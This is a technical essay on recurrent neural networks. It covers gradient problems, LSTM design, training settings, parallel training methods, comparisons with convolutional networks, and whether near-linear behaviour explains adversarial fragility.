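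Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) showed that the difficulty grows with the length of the dependency, and that learning efficiently by gradient descent conflicts with holding information for a long time. The one-number network with U = 2 illustrates the conflict. It reliably stores a sign, because its state drifts to 0.96 or −0.96. At 0.96 the slope of tanh is only 0.083, so the factor per step is 0.17, and after ten steps less than a ten-millionth of the gradient is left. Near zero, however, the slope is 1 and the factor is 2, so starting states of 0.001 and −0.001 end up close to 0.96 and −0.96 after about a dozen steps. The same network can therefore have a vanishing gradient on one sequence and an exploding gradient on another.

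Pascanu and colleagues show that crossing such a boundary, from states that settle at one value to states that settle at another, is enough to make the gradient explode. On a plot of the loss against the weights, the boundary appears as a steep wall. A training step computed on the wall is huge and can move the weights far from where they were.

The Jacobian product also measures how far a small change in an early state moves a late one, and it is a factor in the loss's derivative with respect to each early input. Hochreiter argues in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* that a network resists noise if the determinant of its Jacobian is at most 1 in absolute value, and that a determinant below 1 makes stored information fade. However, the determinant only measures how volumes change. A Jacobian that doubles changes in one direction and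 shrinks changes in another to a quarter has a determinant of 0.5, but it still doubles any change an attacker makes in the first direction.

### What the LSTM's cell state changes

An LSTM updates its cell by cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ. If the gates and the candidate gₜ stay fixed, the derivative of each entry of cₜ with respect to the same entry of cₜ₋₁ is the matching entry of the forget gate fₜ. This direct path contains neither the table U nor a tanh slope. Over many steps, the derivative along it is the product of the forget gates, so the signal fades only as fast as a stored value does. A forget gate near 0 blocks the signal, which is correct when the cell has discarded the old value.

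Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started by requiring the factor to be exactly 1. For a unit connected to itself, the slope of its activation function times the weight must equal 1 at every value, so the unit must be linear. In their 1997 design, which had no forget gate, they fixed the weight of this self-connection at 1 and called it the constant error carousel. They added the input and output gates because a single input weight would otherwise have to store some inputs and ignore others.

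The gates and the candidate do not stay fixed, however. They depend on hₜ₋₁, which depends on cₜ₋₁. For a single cell, the chain rule gives

dcₜ/dcₜ₋₁ = fₜ + sₜ₋₁ · [cₜ₋₁ fₜ(1 − fₜ) U_f + gₜ iₜ(1 − iₜ) U_i + iₜ(1 − gₜ²) U_g]

with sₜ₋₁ = oₜ₋₁ (1 − tanh²(cₜ₋₁)).

Suppose the old cell value is 0.72, its output gate was 0.8, and the new values are f = 0.95, i = 0.1 and g = −0.5. The direct path has a factor of 0.95. With all three recurrent weights at 1, the other paths add 0.03 and the total is 0.98. With the weights at 3 they add 0.10, and the total is 1.05. If that factor held for 100 steps, the signal would grow about 85-fold, although the direct path alone would have reduced it to 0.6%. (The calculation leaves out a further route, through later output gates.)

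Hochreiter and Schmidhuber avoided this growth by leaving the paths through the gates out of the gradient. Their claim of constant error flow holds only when those paths are left out. Most later LSTMs are trained with the full gradient, which can explode. Pascanu and colleagues note that the LSTM design does not explicitly address this problem.

Hochreiter reports early evidence of vanishing gradients from a task with two training sequences, in which the last symbol repeats the first and the network must predict it. With a delay of 100 steps, backpropagation through time failed in every trial, even after 5 million sequences, while the LSTM succeeded in every trial after about 5,000. On a harder task with random symbols between the first and last, the LSTM learned delays of 1,000 steps after 49,000 sequences. These tasks are artificial and very small, so they show that an LSTM can learn long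 delays but not how often it will do so on real data.

### Settings and their failure signs

Backpropagation through time must keep the states of every step until the backward pass uses them. For 64 sequences of 10,000 steps and one layer of 1,000 cells, the gates, candidates and states take about 15 gigabytes. Practitioners therefore cut long sequences into chunks of, for example, 200 steps. They carry the hidden and cell states from one chunk to the next but stop the gradient at the boundary, which drops its long-range terms. This matters little if the gradient shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, since those terms had already vanished. With forget gates of 0.99, a limit of 100 steps discards terms that still had over a third of their strength. A chunk is too short if predictions that depend on inputs further back than its length stop improving.

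Gradient clipping limits the damage from an explosion. If the norm of the gradient g exceeds a threshold, training replaces g with

threshold · g / ‖g‖

A gradient of (30, 40) has norm 50, so clipping its norm to a threshold of 5 scales it down to (3, 4), which has the same direction. Clipping each entry separately would give (5, 5) and change the direction, though Pascanu and colleagues report that the two methods behave similarly in practice. They suggest choosing the threshold based on the average norm over many updates, and found that training was not very sensitive to the exact value. If nearly every update is clipped, the threshold is probably too low.

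In Pascanu and colleagues' 2012 experiments, clipping reduced the error of a network predicting the next character of English text from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. The error on the training text also fell, so clipping had improved the optimisation and not just prevented overfitting. Clipping did not fix vanishing gradients. On a task that required remembering the order of two symbols, training failed with or without clipping once sequences were longer than 20 steps. The researchers then added a penalty that pushes the network to keep the backward signal at a constant size, and training succeeded at every length up to 200 steps. They combined the penalty with clipping because the signal is more likely to explode in a network that preserves it. Clipping changes only the weight updates, so a trained network's output can still change sharply in response to small changes in its input.

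The forget gate's initial bias determines whether an LSTM can retain information usefully when training begins. With a bias of 0 and the rest of the gate's input near zero, the gate's value is 0.5, and only 0.1% of a stored value remains after ten steps. A bias of 3 raises the gate's value to 0.95. If the bias is too low, the network learns short patterns quickly but never learns long ones. If it is very high, the cell state may grow too large, as in the original LSTM design.

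The starting values of U have a similar effect on a plain network. With 100 hidden numbers and random entries whose standard deviation is 0.1, the largest eigenvalue of U is close to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it is close to 0.1, and the signal shrinks about tenfold per step. Many builders start with an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of any vector it multiplies, so at first only the tanh slopes can shrink the signal. Pascanu and colleagues warn against relying on small weights and a penalty that keeps them small, because this prevents exploding gradients but makes everything the network has stored fade exponentially.

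Dropout counters overfitting by setting randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero during training, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Making a new random choice at every time step would erase the network's memory. If each stored number survives a step with probability 0.9, it survives 100 steps with probability of about 0.00003. Builders can instead apply dropout only between layers, or zero the same numbers throughout a sequence. If the network loses its long-range accuracy when dropout is on, a likely cause is the way dropout is applied to the recurrent connections.

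Normalisation rescales the numbers entering a layer so that their average and spread stay steady. Layer normalisation computes both from the numbers at a single step of a single sequence. Batch normalisation computes them across many sequences, which is harder in a recurrent network because the right values may differ from step to step, and the training data may contain few sequences that reach the late steps. If a model with batch normalisation does well at the lengths it trained on but fails just beyond them, it may lack reliable values for the later steps.

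With gradient clipping, the longest possible step in plain gradient descent is the learning rate times the threshold, so halving either one halves that limit. The loss jumps or climbs if the learning rate is too high and falls very slowly if it is too low.

| Sign | Likely causes | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss spikes or overflows | Exploding gradient, learning rate too high | Gradient norm before clipping, at the spike | Clip, or lower the learning rate |
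| Early inputs have no effect | Vanishing gradient, short chunks, low forget-gate offsets | Swap early inputs and see whether the loss changes | Raise the offsets, lengthen the chunks |
| Training loss falls while loss on unseen data rises | Overfitting | Plot both losses | Dropout, a smaller network, more data, or an earlier stop |
| Both losses stay high | Low learning rate, low clipping threshold, gates stuck near 0 or 1 | Share of clipped updates, range of gate values | Raise the rate or threshold, or restart with smaller weights |

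Exploding gradients are much easier to confirm than vanishing ones. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) points out that the gradient norm reveals an explosion directly. A derivative near zero is ambiguous, because the late output may not actually depend on the early input, or the network may have failed to learn that it does. A synthetic task like Hochreiter's removes this ambiguity because the answer depends only on the first symbol, so if the network fails, the fault is in its design or settings.

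### The parallel scan

An LSTM must process a sequence one step at a time, so its training time grows in proportion to the sequence's length. A graphics processor can do thousands of calculations at once, but only across different sequences and across the cells within a single step.

A linear recurrence hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ avoids the wait if a and b depend only on the inputs, because neighbouring steps then merge as they do in Mamba: (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) become (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂). A parallel scan arranges these merges so that every intermediate state comes out, as well as the last one. In the first round each step merges with its left neighbour. In the second round each result merges with the one two places to its left, then four places, and so on. Here are four steps, starting from a state of 0:

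| Step | Given (a, b) | After round 1 | After round 2 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0) | (0.45, 0.9) | (0.45, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| 3 | (0.1, 2) | (0.09, 2) | (0.045, 2.09) | 2.09 |
| 4 | (0.5, 4) | (0.05, 5) | (0.0225, 5.045) | 5.045 |

The last column matches the result of running the recurrence one step at a time. For 1,024 steps, this simple version performs about 9,200 merges in its ten rounds, far more arithmetic than the 1,024 sequential updates. The scan can still be much faster because many of its operations run at the same time, as *PaPi* (2026) explains. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) notes that the time grows only with the logarithm of the length while there are enough processors for the whole sequence. For longer sequences, the hardware must work in batches,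 which limits the speed-up.

The method is older than the LSTM. *Oscillatory State-Space Models* (2024) traces it to work by Kogge and Stone in 1973 and names Martin and Cundy's 2017 paper among the first to apply it to recurrent networks. The method later became a central part of Mamba and other state space models.

The shape of the multiplier aₜ matters as much as linearity. With 100 hidden numbers, each merge takes a million multiplications if aₜ is a full table, because it multiplies two 100-by-100 tables, but only about 200 if the table is diagonal. Most of these models, including Mamba, therefore use diagonal tables. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) lets hidden numbers mix within small blocks, and reports that its scans still run more than a hundred times faster than a sequential reference version.

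### LSTMs that train in parallel

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, made the LSTM fit the scan by removing hₜ₋₁ from its gates and its candidate. They also removed both tanh functions and the output gate, which leaves

hₜ = fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

where f, i and g depend only on xₜ. On an older graphics processor, a training step of this minLSTM took 2.97 milliseconds for sequences of 512 steps and 3.41 for 4,096. That was 235 and 1,361 times faster than an LSTM. The comparison flatters the new design, because Feng and colleagues wrote both networks in plain PyTorch and did not use the library's much faster built-in LSTM. The minimal versions also needed about 88% more memory.

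The simpler gates limit a single layer because they no longer depend on what the network has stored. On the task of copying marked tokens out of filler, one layer of minLSTM scored 37.6%, two scored 85.7% and three scored 96.0%. The upper layers take the states of the layer below as input, so their gates do depend on earlier inputs.

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple showed in *ParaRNN* (2025) that an LSTM can keep hₜ₋₁ in its gates and still train in parallel. They treat all the hidden states of a sequence as unknowns in one large system of equations and solve it with Newton's method. They guess every state, replace the network near the guess with a linear one built from its Jacobians, and solve that linear recurrence with a scan. The solution becomes the next guess, and three rounds were enough in all their experiments. The backward pass needs no guessing because it is already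 a linear recurrence once the forward states are known. The gradient at each step is a Jacobian times the gradient at the step after it, plus a local term.

They report speeds up to 665 times that of a naive sequential version. At 512 steps, their fastest LSTM code took about two thirds as long as Mamba, while a less specialised version took about twice as long as Mamba, so the result depends heavily on custom programming. They also had to make the recurrent weights diagonal to keep the Jacobians small, so each cell receives its own past state but not those of the other cells in its layer. Information from different cells is mixed in the layers between the recurrent ones.

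A single layer of the modified LSTM, which has nonlinear gates, solved the parity task perfectly. Mamba-2, which lacks this ability because it is linear, scored 51%, about the level of guessing. But Mamba-2 was the better language model. At roughly 7 billion weights, it reached a perplexity of 8.62, compared with 9.16 for the modified LSTM and 9.55 for a Transformer (lower is better).

Newton's method can also fail to save time. Danieli and colleagues note that it always reaches the right states after as many rounds as there are steps, but if it needs that many, the sequential version is faster. An error in one guessed state travels to later states through the Jacobian product, so the method should converge quickly when small changes shrink over time and slowly when they grow. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) draws on work that treats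 this kind of predictability as the condition for parallelising nonlinear networks.

*Parallel-in-Time Training* (2026) split a nonlinear network's million-step sequence across four graphics processors, which cut the forward and backward passes from 209 to 52 milliseconds. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) combines states in a tree, with nonlinear gates at each merge, so it needs neither a linear update nor Newton's method. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes another recent design, M²RNN, which keeps a nonlinear update and as a result is trained sequentially.

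## Which parts of the design recurrent and convolutional networks share

Unrolling a recurrent network for training also makes it easier to compare with a convolutional one. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) treats both as feed-forward networks in which many connections share a weight. A convolutional layer reuses each filter at every position, but the next layer has its own filters. *Balanced and Deterministic Weight-sharing Helps Network Performance* (2023) points out that an unrolled recurrent network uses the same weights in every layer.

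An ordinary layer computes σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ z⁽ˡ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾), while step t of a recurrent network computes tanh(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ + b), which also takes in a new input. The recurrent step fits the ordinary form exactly if z holds the hidden state and all the inputs not yet read. Each layer then updates the hidden state from the first unread input and passes the others on unchanged, moved up one place. A sequence of 1,000 steps therefore gives a network 1,000 layers deep, while a ten-layer CNN has the same depth however long its input is.

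### A recurrence that is also a convolution

For one kind of recurrent network the overlap is exact. Take hₜ = a hₜ₋₁ + b xₜ with fixed numbers a and b, and start from h₀ = 0. The first three states are

h₁ = b x₁

h₂ = b x₂ + ab x₁

h₃ = b x₃ + ab x₂ + a²b x₁

Suppose the pattern holds up to step t − 1. Multiplying hₜ₋₁ by a raises every power of a by one, and adding b xₜ supplies the missing first term. The pattern therefore holds at step t too:

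hₜ = b xₜ + ab xₜ₋₁ + a²b xₜ₋₂ + … + aᵗ⁻¹b x₁

This is a convolution with the filter b, ab, a²b and so on. The filter multiplies the newest input by b, and inputs before the start of the sequence count as zero. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the recurrence turns the inputs 1, 2 and 4 into the states 1, 2.5 and 5.25. The filter gives the same third state, 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.25.

*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) unrolls state space models in the same way, with matrices in place of a and b. If the matrix that multiplies the state is diagonal, computing the filter requires only powers of single numbers. In *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2026), Saadatmand, Webb and colleagues compute such a filter and apply it with the fast Fourier transform, a standard way to speed up long convolutions. The computing time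 grows only slightly faster than the length of the sequence.

This filter has only two adjustable numbers, whatever its length, while an ordinary filter of width 10 has ten. How closely a short filter approximates the recurrence depends on a. At a = 0.5, a filter of width 10 is nearly exact, because the weights beyond the tenth make up less than 0.1% of the total. At a = 0.99, keeping the remainder below 0.1% takes a width of 688. A linear recurrence can also reproduce any short filter that uses no future inputs, by storing the last few inputs in its state and shifting them along by one place at each step.

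A tanh breaks the equality because doubling a convolution's input must double its output. The earlier one-number network, with W = 1 and U = 0.5, turns the inputs 1, 0, 0 into a final state of 0.18. The inputs 2, 0, 0 give 0.22 instead of the 0.36 that a convolution would give, so no fixed filter can produce both results.

Gates that depend on the input also break the equivalence with convolution. If hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜ, the weight on an earlier input x_k is b_k times every a from step k+1 to step t. The state is still a weighted sum of the inputs, but the weights change from one sequence to the next. Mamba works this way, and an LSTM adds tanh functions and gates that depend on the previous hidden state.

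Practical state space models put an activation function between their layers, so a stack of layers with fixed a and b is a CNN with very long filters. *The Effect of Depth on the Expressivity of Deep Linear State-Space Models* (2025) notes that without the activation functions, even a deep stack would be a single convolution.

### From the LSTM's cell to residual connections

The designs also overlap because builders of feed-forward networks borrowed from the LSTM. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, moved its gates from time to depth. A highway layer computes

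y = T(x) ⊙ H(x) + C(x) ⊙ x

where H is an ordinary layer, the gate T sets how much of its result to add, and the gate C sets how much of the input to carry over. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) likens the two to the LSTM's input and forget gates. In the usual version C = 1 − T, which gives exactly the form of the GRU's update. The main difference is that each highway layer has its own weights. Srivastava and colleagues report that gradient descent could train highway networks with hundreds of layers directly.

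Fixing both gates of a highway layer at 1 gives y = H(x) + x, the residual connection, which image networks have used widely since 2015. *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016) describes residual networks as variants of highway layers. Like residual networks, the original LSTM of 1997 carried its previous state forward unscaled, because it had no forget gate.

When a layer's input is a single number x, the derivative across a plain layer is H′(x), and across a residual layer it is 1 + H′(x). If H′ is 0.1 at every layer, 20 plain layers shrink the training signal by a factor of 10²⁰, while 20 residual layers enlarge it 6.7 times. The layers scale a small change in the input by the same factors as it passes forward.

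*Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) shows that a residual network with the same weights in every layer is a recurrent network that receives its input only at the first step. In a 2016 test on CIFAR-10, sharing the weights preserved most of the network's performance. This recurrent network processes a still image by repeating one layer, so its steps don't correspond to time in the data.

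### Reach, order and activation functions

The stretch of input that can affect one output is called its receptive field. With filters of width 3, each convolutional layer extends it by two positions, so ten layers cover 21. Dilated convolutions extend it much faster by leaving gaps between the inputs the filter covers. With a gap factor (dilation) of d, a backward-looking filter f of width k computes

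F(s) = f(0) xₛ + f(1) xₛ₋d + … + f(k−1) xₛ₋₍ₖ₋₁₎d

If the dilation doubles from layer to layer, from 1 up to 512, ten layers with filters of width 3 cover 2,047 positions.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) presents such a design, called a temporal convolutional network (TCN). The TCN uses only current and past inputs, as a one-directional LSTM does. Each block has two dilated convolutions with ReLU and a residual connection around them.

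An input outside the receptive field of a temporal convolutional network (TCN) has no effect on the output. An LSTM has no such cut-off, so any earlier input can in principle still matter, though the forget gates may have shrunk its effect to almost nothing. As the gradient passes back from an output to an input, it goes through a fixed number of layers in a TCN, but through every time step between them in an LSTM.

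A convolutional layer can process all positions in a sequence at once, which an LSTM normally can't. When inputs arrive one at a time, however, the LSTM only has to store its hidden and cell states, whereas a temporal convolutional network must keep data from its whole receptive field.

The choice of activation function is less fundamental, because a CNN can have gates too. Bai and colleagues tested a temporal convolutional network in which the output of one convolution, passed through a sigmoid, multiplied the output of another. At equal model size, the gates lowered perplexity on a small body of text from 88.68 to 87.94, but on a memory task they made the loss over a hundred times larger.

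Recurrent and convolutional networks are trained in much the same way. Both learn by gradient descent on losses such as cross-entropy, and Bai and colleagues found that gradient clipping also helped their convolutional networks on the larger tasks.

### Counting the weights

An LSTM layer with 128 inputs and 128 cells computes four weighted sums. Each uses 128 × 128 weights for the input, another 128 × 128 for the previous hidden state, and 128 offsets. A convolution of width 3 uses 128 × 128 weights for each of its three positions, plus 128 offsets.

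| Layer with 128 numbers in and 128 out | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 32,896 |
| Convolution, width 3 | 49,280 |
| GRU | 98,688 |
| Convolution, width 8 | 131,200 |
| LSTM | 131,584 |

The LSTM layer has 2.7 times as many parameters as the width-3 convolution, and about as many as a convolution of width 8. PyTorch's LSTM layer has 132,096 parameters because it stores two offsets per gate unit instead of one.

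### Accuracy on clean data

Bai and colleagues compared the TCN with LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks on eleven tasks, most of them long used to test recurrent networks. They kept model sizes roughly equal on most tasks. They searched over the optimiser, learning rate, dropout, clipping threshold and forget-gate offset for the recurrent networks, but did little tuning of the TCN.

Two tasks present each MNIST digit one pixel at a time over 784 steps, one in the normal order and the other in a fixed shuffled order. In the adding problem, the network must add two marked numbers from a sequence of 600. In the copying task, it must repeat ten digits after a delay of 1,000 steps. In the other tasks, it must predict music or text.

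| Task (measure) | LSTM | GRU | Plain RNN | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits by pixel (accuracy, %) | 87.2 | 96.2 | 21.5 | 99.0 |
| Digits, shuffled (accuracy, %) | 85.7 | 87.3 | 25.3 | 97.2 |
| Adding problem (loss) | 0.164 | 0.000053 | 0.177 | 0.000058 |
| Copying (loss) | 0.0204 | 0.0197 | 0.0202 | 0.000035 |
| Bach chorales (loss) | 8.45 | 8.43 | 8.91 | 8.10 |
| Folk tunes (loss) | 3.29 | 3.46 | 4.05 | 3.07 |
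| Words, Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 78.93 | 92.48 | 114.50 | 88.68 |
| Words, Wikitext-103 (perplexity) | 48.4 | – | – | 45.19 |
| Words, LAMBADA (perplexity) | 4,186 | – | 14,725 | 1,279 |
| Characters, Penn Treebank (bits) | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.48 | 1.31 |
| Characters, text8 (bits) | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.69 | 1.45 |

The TCN performed best on nine tasks and nearly tied with the GRU on the adding problem. The LSTM was clearly best on words from the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. In a further copying test with networks of about 10,000 weights, the TCN recalled every digit at every delay tested. The LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the delay reached 50 steps, and the GRU's before it reached 200. Bai and colleagues concluded that the unlimited memory of recurrent networks is largely absent in practice.

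That conclusion needs some care, because the TCN's depth and filter width were chosen so that its receptive field covered each task, while the LSTM had to learn how long to remember. On the copying task, a TCN with filters of width 3 or less did no better than guessing. The LSTM figures for Wikitext-103 and LAMBADA came from earlier work. More specialised recurrent networks also did much better than the ones in the table. A larger LSTM variant had already reached a perplexity of 47.7 on the Penn Treebank, and a GRU with dilated connections matched the TCN's 99.0% on digits.

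More recent results are mixed. In 2026, Saadatmand and colleagues compared classifiers on 59 collections of time series. On the 30 collections in the UEA archive, HInception, a CNN with both learned and hand-designed filters, had an average error of 29.9%, and a simpler CNN called FCN had 31.8%. The GRU had 34.4% and the LSTM 40.4%. Their own model, MS4N, had the lowest error, 28.3%. Its core is a linear recurrence with fixed coefficients, and they compute this recurrence as a convolution.

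On seven audio collections, the GRU had a better average rank than either CNN, but its average error was higher than HInception's, at 23.3% against 18.7%. The higher average came from one collection, full-length recordings of the ten spoken digits, where the GRU's error was 90%, the same as guessing. On a shortened version of those recordings, its error was 5.5%, compared with 7.4% for HInception. The LSTM and FCN failed on both versions, so neither a recurrent nor a convolutional design guarantees success on long inputs.

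Bagladi and Gulyás (2026), in *Neural Networks for Temporal Pattern Recognition and Dynamic Arm Gesture Speed Estimation*, ranked 18 designs on ten artificial tasks and found two GRU variants and two convolutional networks at the top. This is weak evidence about LSTMs, because the LSTM they tested had 16 parameters and the best GRU variant had 1,921.

### Networks that combine the two

A CNN-LSTM feeds the output of a CNN into an LSTM. For video, the CNN turns each frame into a list of numbers, the LSTM processes the lists in order, and a final layer labels the clip from the last hidden state. For sound or sensor data, convolution and pooling can shorten the sequence before it reaches the LSTM. For example, two rounds of pooling by four reduce 16,000 steps to 1,000. The whole network can train together because the gradient passes from the LSTM back through the CNN to the raw input.

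A ConvLSTM puts the convolution inside the cell. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, designed it to forecast rain from radar maps. The input, hidden state and cell state all become grids, with several numbers at each point. Convolutions replace the multiplications by full tables, so that, leaving out the peepholes, the forget gate is

fₜ = σ(W_f ∗ Xₜ + U_f ∗ Hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

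The other gates and the candidate change in the same way, while the cell update stays the same. Each point on the grid depends directly only on its neighbours, but the influence of an input spreads over time. With 5-by-5 filters, an input from k steps ago can affect points up to 2k + 2 places away.

Shi and colleagues first tested the design on artificial videos of two bouncing handwritten digits. The networks were given ten frames and had to predict the next ten. A standard LSTM with 142.7 million parameters had a loss of 4,832, while a three-layer ConvLSTM with 7.6 million had a loss of 3,671. When the team shrank the filters on the hidden state to a single point and enlarged those on the input, the three-layer network's loss rose to 4,232. Letting information spread across the grid between steps therefore seems to matter, but because both sets of filters changed, the smaller hidden-state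 filters may not account for the whole rise.

The ConvLSTM predicted rainfall with a mean squared error of 1.420 on radar maps from 97 rainy days in Hong Kong, compared with 1.684 for the best version of the local observatory's forecasting method and 1.865 for the standard LSTM. The standard LSTM had to learn separate weights for every pair of locations, even though clouds move in much the same way across a map.

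| Property | LSTM | Convolutional network | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused weights | Same weights at every step | Same filter at every position | Yes |
| Training | Gradient descent on standard losses | Gradient descent on standard losses | Yes |
| Path that adds to a stored value | Cell state, from step to step | Residual connections, from layer to layer | In many later CNNs |
| Activation functions | Sigmoid and tanh | Mostly ReLU, sometimes gates | Partly |
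| Response to past inputs | Weights vary through the gates | Fixed filters in each layer, unless gated | Only if the recurrence is linear with fixed coefficients |
| Depth | Grows with the sequence | Fixed number of layers | No |
| Reach | All earlier inputs, usually fading | Fixed receptive field | No |
| Order of computation | Normally step by step | All positions of a layer at once | No |
| Storage when inputs arrive one by one | Hidden and cell states | Data from the receptive field | No |

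## Whether the shared properties predict shared brittleness

The properties that LSTMs share with convolutional networks make shared brittleness likely only if one of those properties causes brittleness. Weight reuse probably isn't the cause, because Szegedy and colleagues fooled fully connected networks, which reuse no weights, on MNIST. Researchers have instead blamed near-linear behaviour, the number of inputs, and fragile patterns in the training data. These explanations lead to different expectations for an LSTM.

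### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues blame near-linear behaviour. Applied to LSTMs, their argument has three premises:

1. A weighted sum of many inputs changes a lot if every input moves slightly in the direction of its weight's sign.
2. Networks that are easy to train respond to small input changes almost as a weighted sum would.
3. LSTMs are such networks, because researchers designed them to behave linearly. So are networks with ReLU or maxout units (a maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums).

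If all three hold, a small change that follows the signs of the gradient should fool an LSTM just as it fools a CNN.

The first premise is simple algebra. If w holds the weights and η the changes to the inputs, then w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η. With each entry of η limited to ε, the extra term is largest when every entry is ε times the sign of its weight. Each input then adds ε times the size of its weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total is

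ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

For ε = 0.1, m = 0.1 and the n = 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the sum changes by εmn = 7.84. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is εm√n, or 0.28, when all weights have the same size. The deliberate change moves the sum 28 times as far, which is why a network can withstand noise and still fail under attack.

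The effect can be seen in isolation in logistic regression, which passes a single weighted sum through a sigmoid. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell threes from sevens, and FGSM at a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A classifier can therefore be fragile without being deep or highly nonlinear. To support the second premise, they point out that the same one-step attack also works on deep networks. At the same budget, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits.

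They also tested a much less linear design, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attacks were hard to train.

The third premise is the least secure, because Goodfellow and colleagues did not test it and an LSTM's gates respond to its input. They argue that builders tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve. But an LSTM's gate is most useful near 0 or 1, where the curve is flat.

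The argument also applies only to what ordinary training produces. A network with enough hidden units can in principle represent a function that stays constant around every training example, but nothing in ordinary training favors such a function.

### The worst-case sum in a recurrence

Goodfellow and colleagues did not extend their sum to a recurrence, but the extension is short. It is arithmetic, not a measurement. Take hₜ = a hₜ₋₁ + b xₜ. Because this recurrence is also a convolution, an input from k steps ago has the weight aᵏb in the current state. If an attacker may change each of T inputs by up to ε, the last state moves by at most

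ε|b| (1 + |a| + |a|² + … + |a|ᵀ⁻¹) = ε|b| (1 − |a|ᵀ) / (1 − |a|)

as long as |a| is not 1. For a sequence of 100 steps, the table gives the movement as a multiple of ε|b|:

| a | Worst case | Typical, with random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 63.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 170 | 17.7 | 9.6 |

With a = 0.5, the attacker gains as much as from two full-strength inputs, however long the sequence is. With a = 0.99, the attacker gains as much as from 63. Longer memory therefore helps the attacker in the same way as more pixels in an image. If every step brings 39 inputs with an average absolute weight of 0.1, |b| becomes 3.9. Changing each input by at most 0.1 can then move the state by almost 25 at a = 0.99, but by less than 0.8 at a = 0.5.

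How far the state moves in absolute terms can be misleading, because a long memory may also enlarge or shrink the useful signal. In a GRU with a constant gate, b equals 1 − a, so the state is a weighted average. At a = 0.99, a change of ε at each of 100 steps moves the state by only 0.63ε in total.

Whether this averaging protects the network depends on the signal. If the inputs vary independently from step to step with standard deviation s, the state's standard deviation is only 0.066s, so the attack has the same advantage over ordinary variation as in the table. If the useful signal is instead a constant level, averaging preserves it and the advantage disappears. A long memory should therefore make a network most fragile when the answer depends on many weak, independent clues.

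The calculation supports Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that models that are easy to optimise are easy to perturb. The training signal and a change to an input shrink by the same factors, so an LSTM that can learn from an input 100 steps ago will also carry a change in that input 100 steps forward.

In an LSTM, the forget gate takes the place of *a*. An attacker can change the gate's value, so the sum for fixed gates is not an upper limit for a real LSTM.

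### What a test of linearity found

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Along a straight line between two inputs, its output changes at a constant rate until some ReLU switches on or off, where a new piece begins. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) presented an algorithm that finds every piece on such a line. They used it to test the strictest form of the second premise, which requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same piece.

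They drew one line from each test image to its FGSM version and another to a version with random changes of the same size, then counted the pieces per unit of length. The lines to the FGSM versions crossed many pieces. In one set of comparisons, an ordinarily trained network had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces in the FGSM direction as in the random one, though about a quarter of the lines showed no excess.

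The network could have many linear pieces and still be close to linear if their slopes were nearly the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was over 250%, which means a straight-line estimate from the original image was a poor approximation of the network. They concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

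This result counts against the second premise but does not affect the first, which is only algebra. FGSM also does not need an accurate estimate of the slope, because it succeeds if enough of the derivatives keep their signs for long enough. Part of the 250% may come from images where the starting gradient was very small, so even a modest change was a large relative error.

The same experiments showed that networks hardened against attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. This makes sense if robustness depends more on how steep a function is than on how straight it is, since a linear function with small weights is robust and a curved one is still fragile if it changes quickly within the budget.

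*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) offers different evidence against a simple linear picture. Bell measured the angle at which lines between images cross the decision boundary, where a classifier's answer changes. Lines to adversarial images crossed it farther from a right angle than lines between natural images did. If the boundary were flat, the shortest line to it would meet it at a right angle. Bell suggests that the boundary's shape may help explain why adversarial inputs are easy to find, but this gives no definite prediction for LSTMs.

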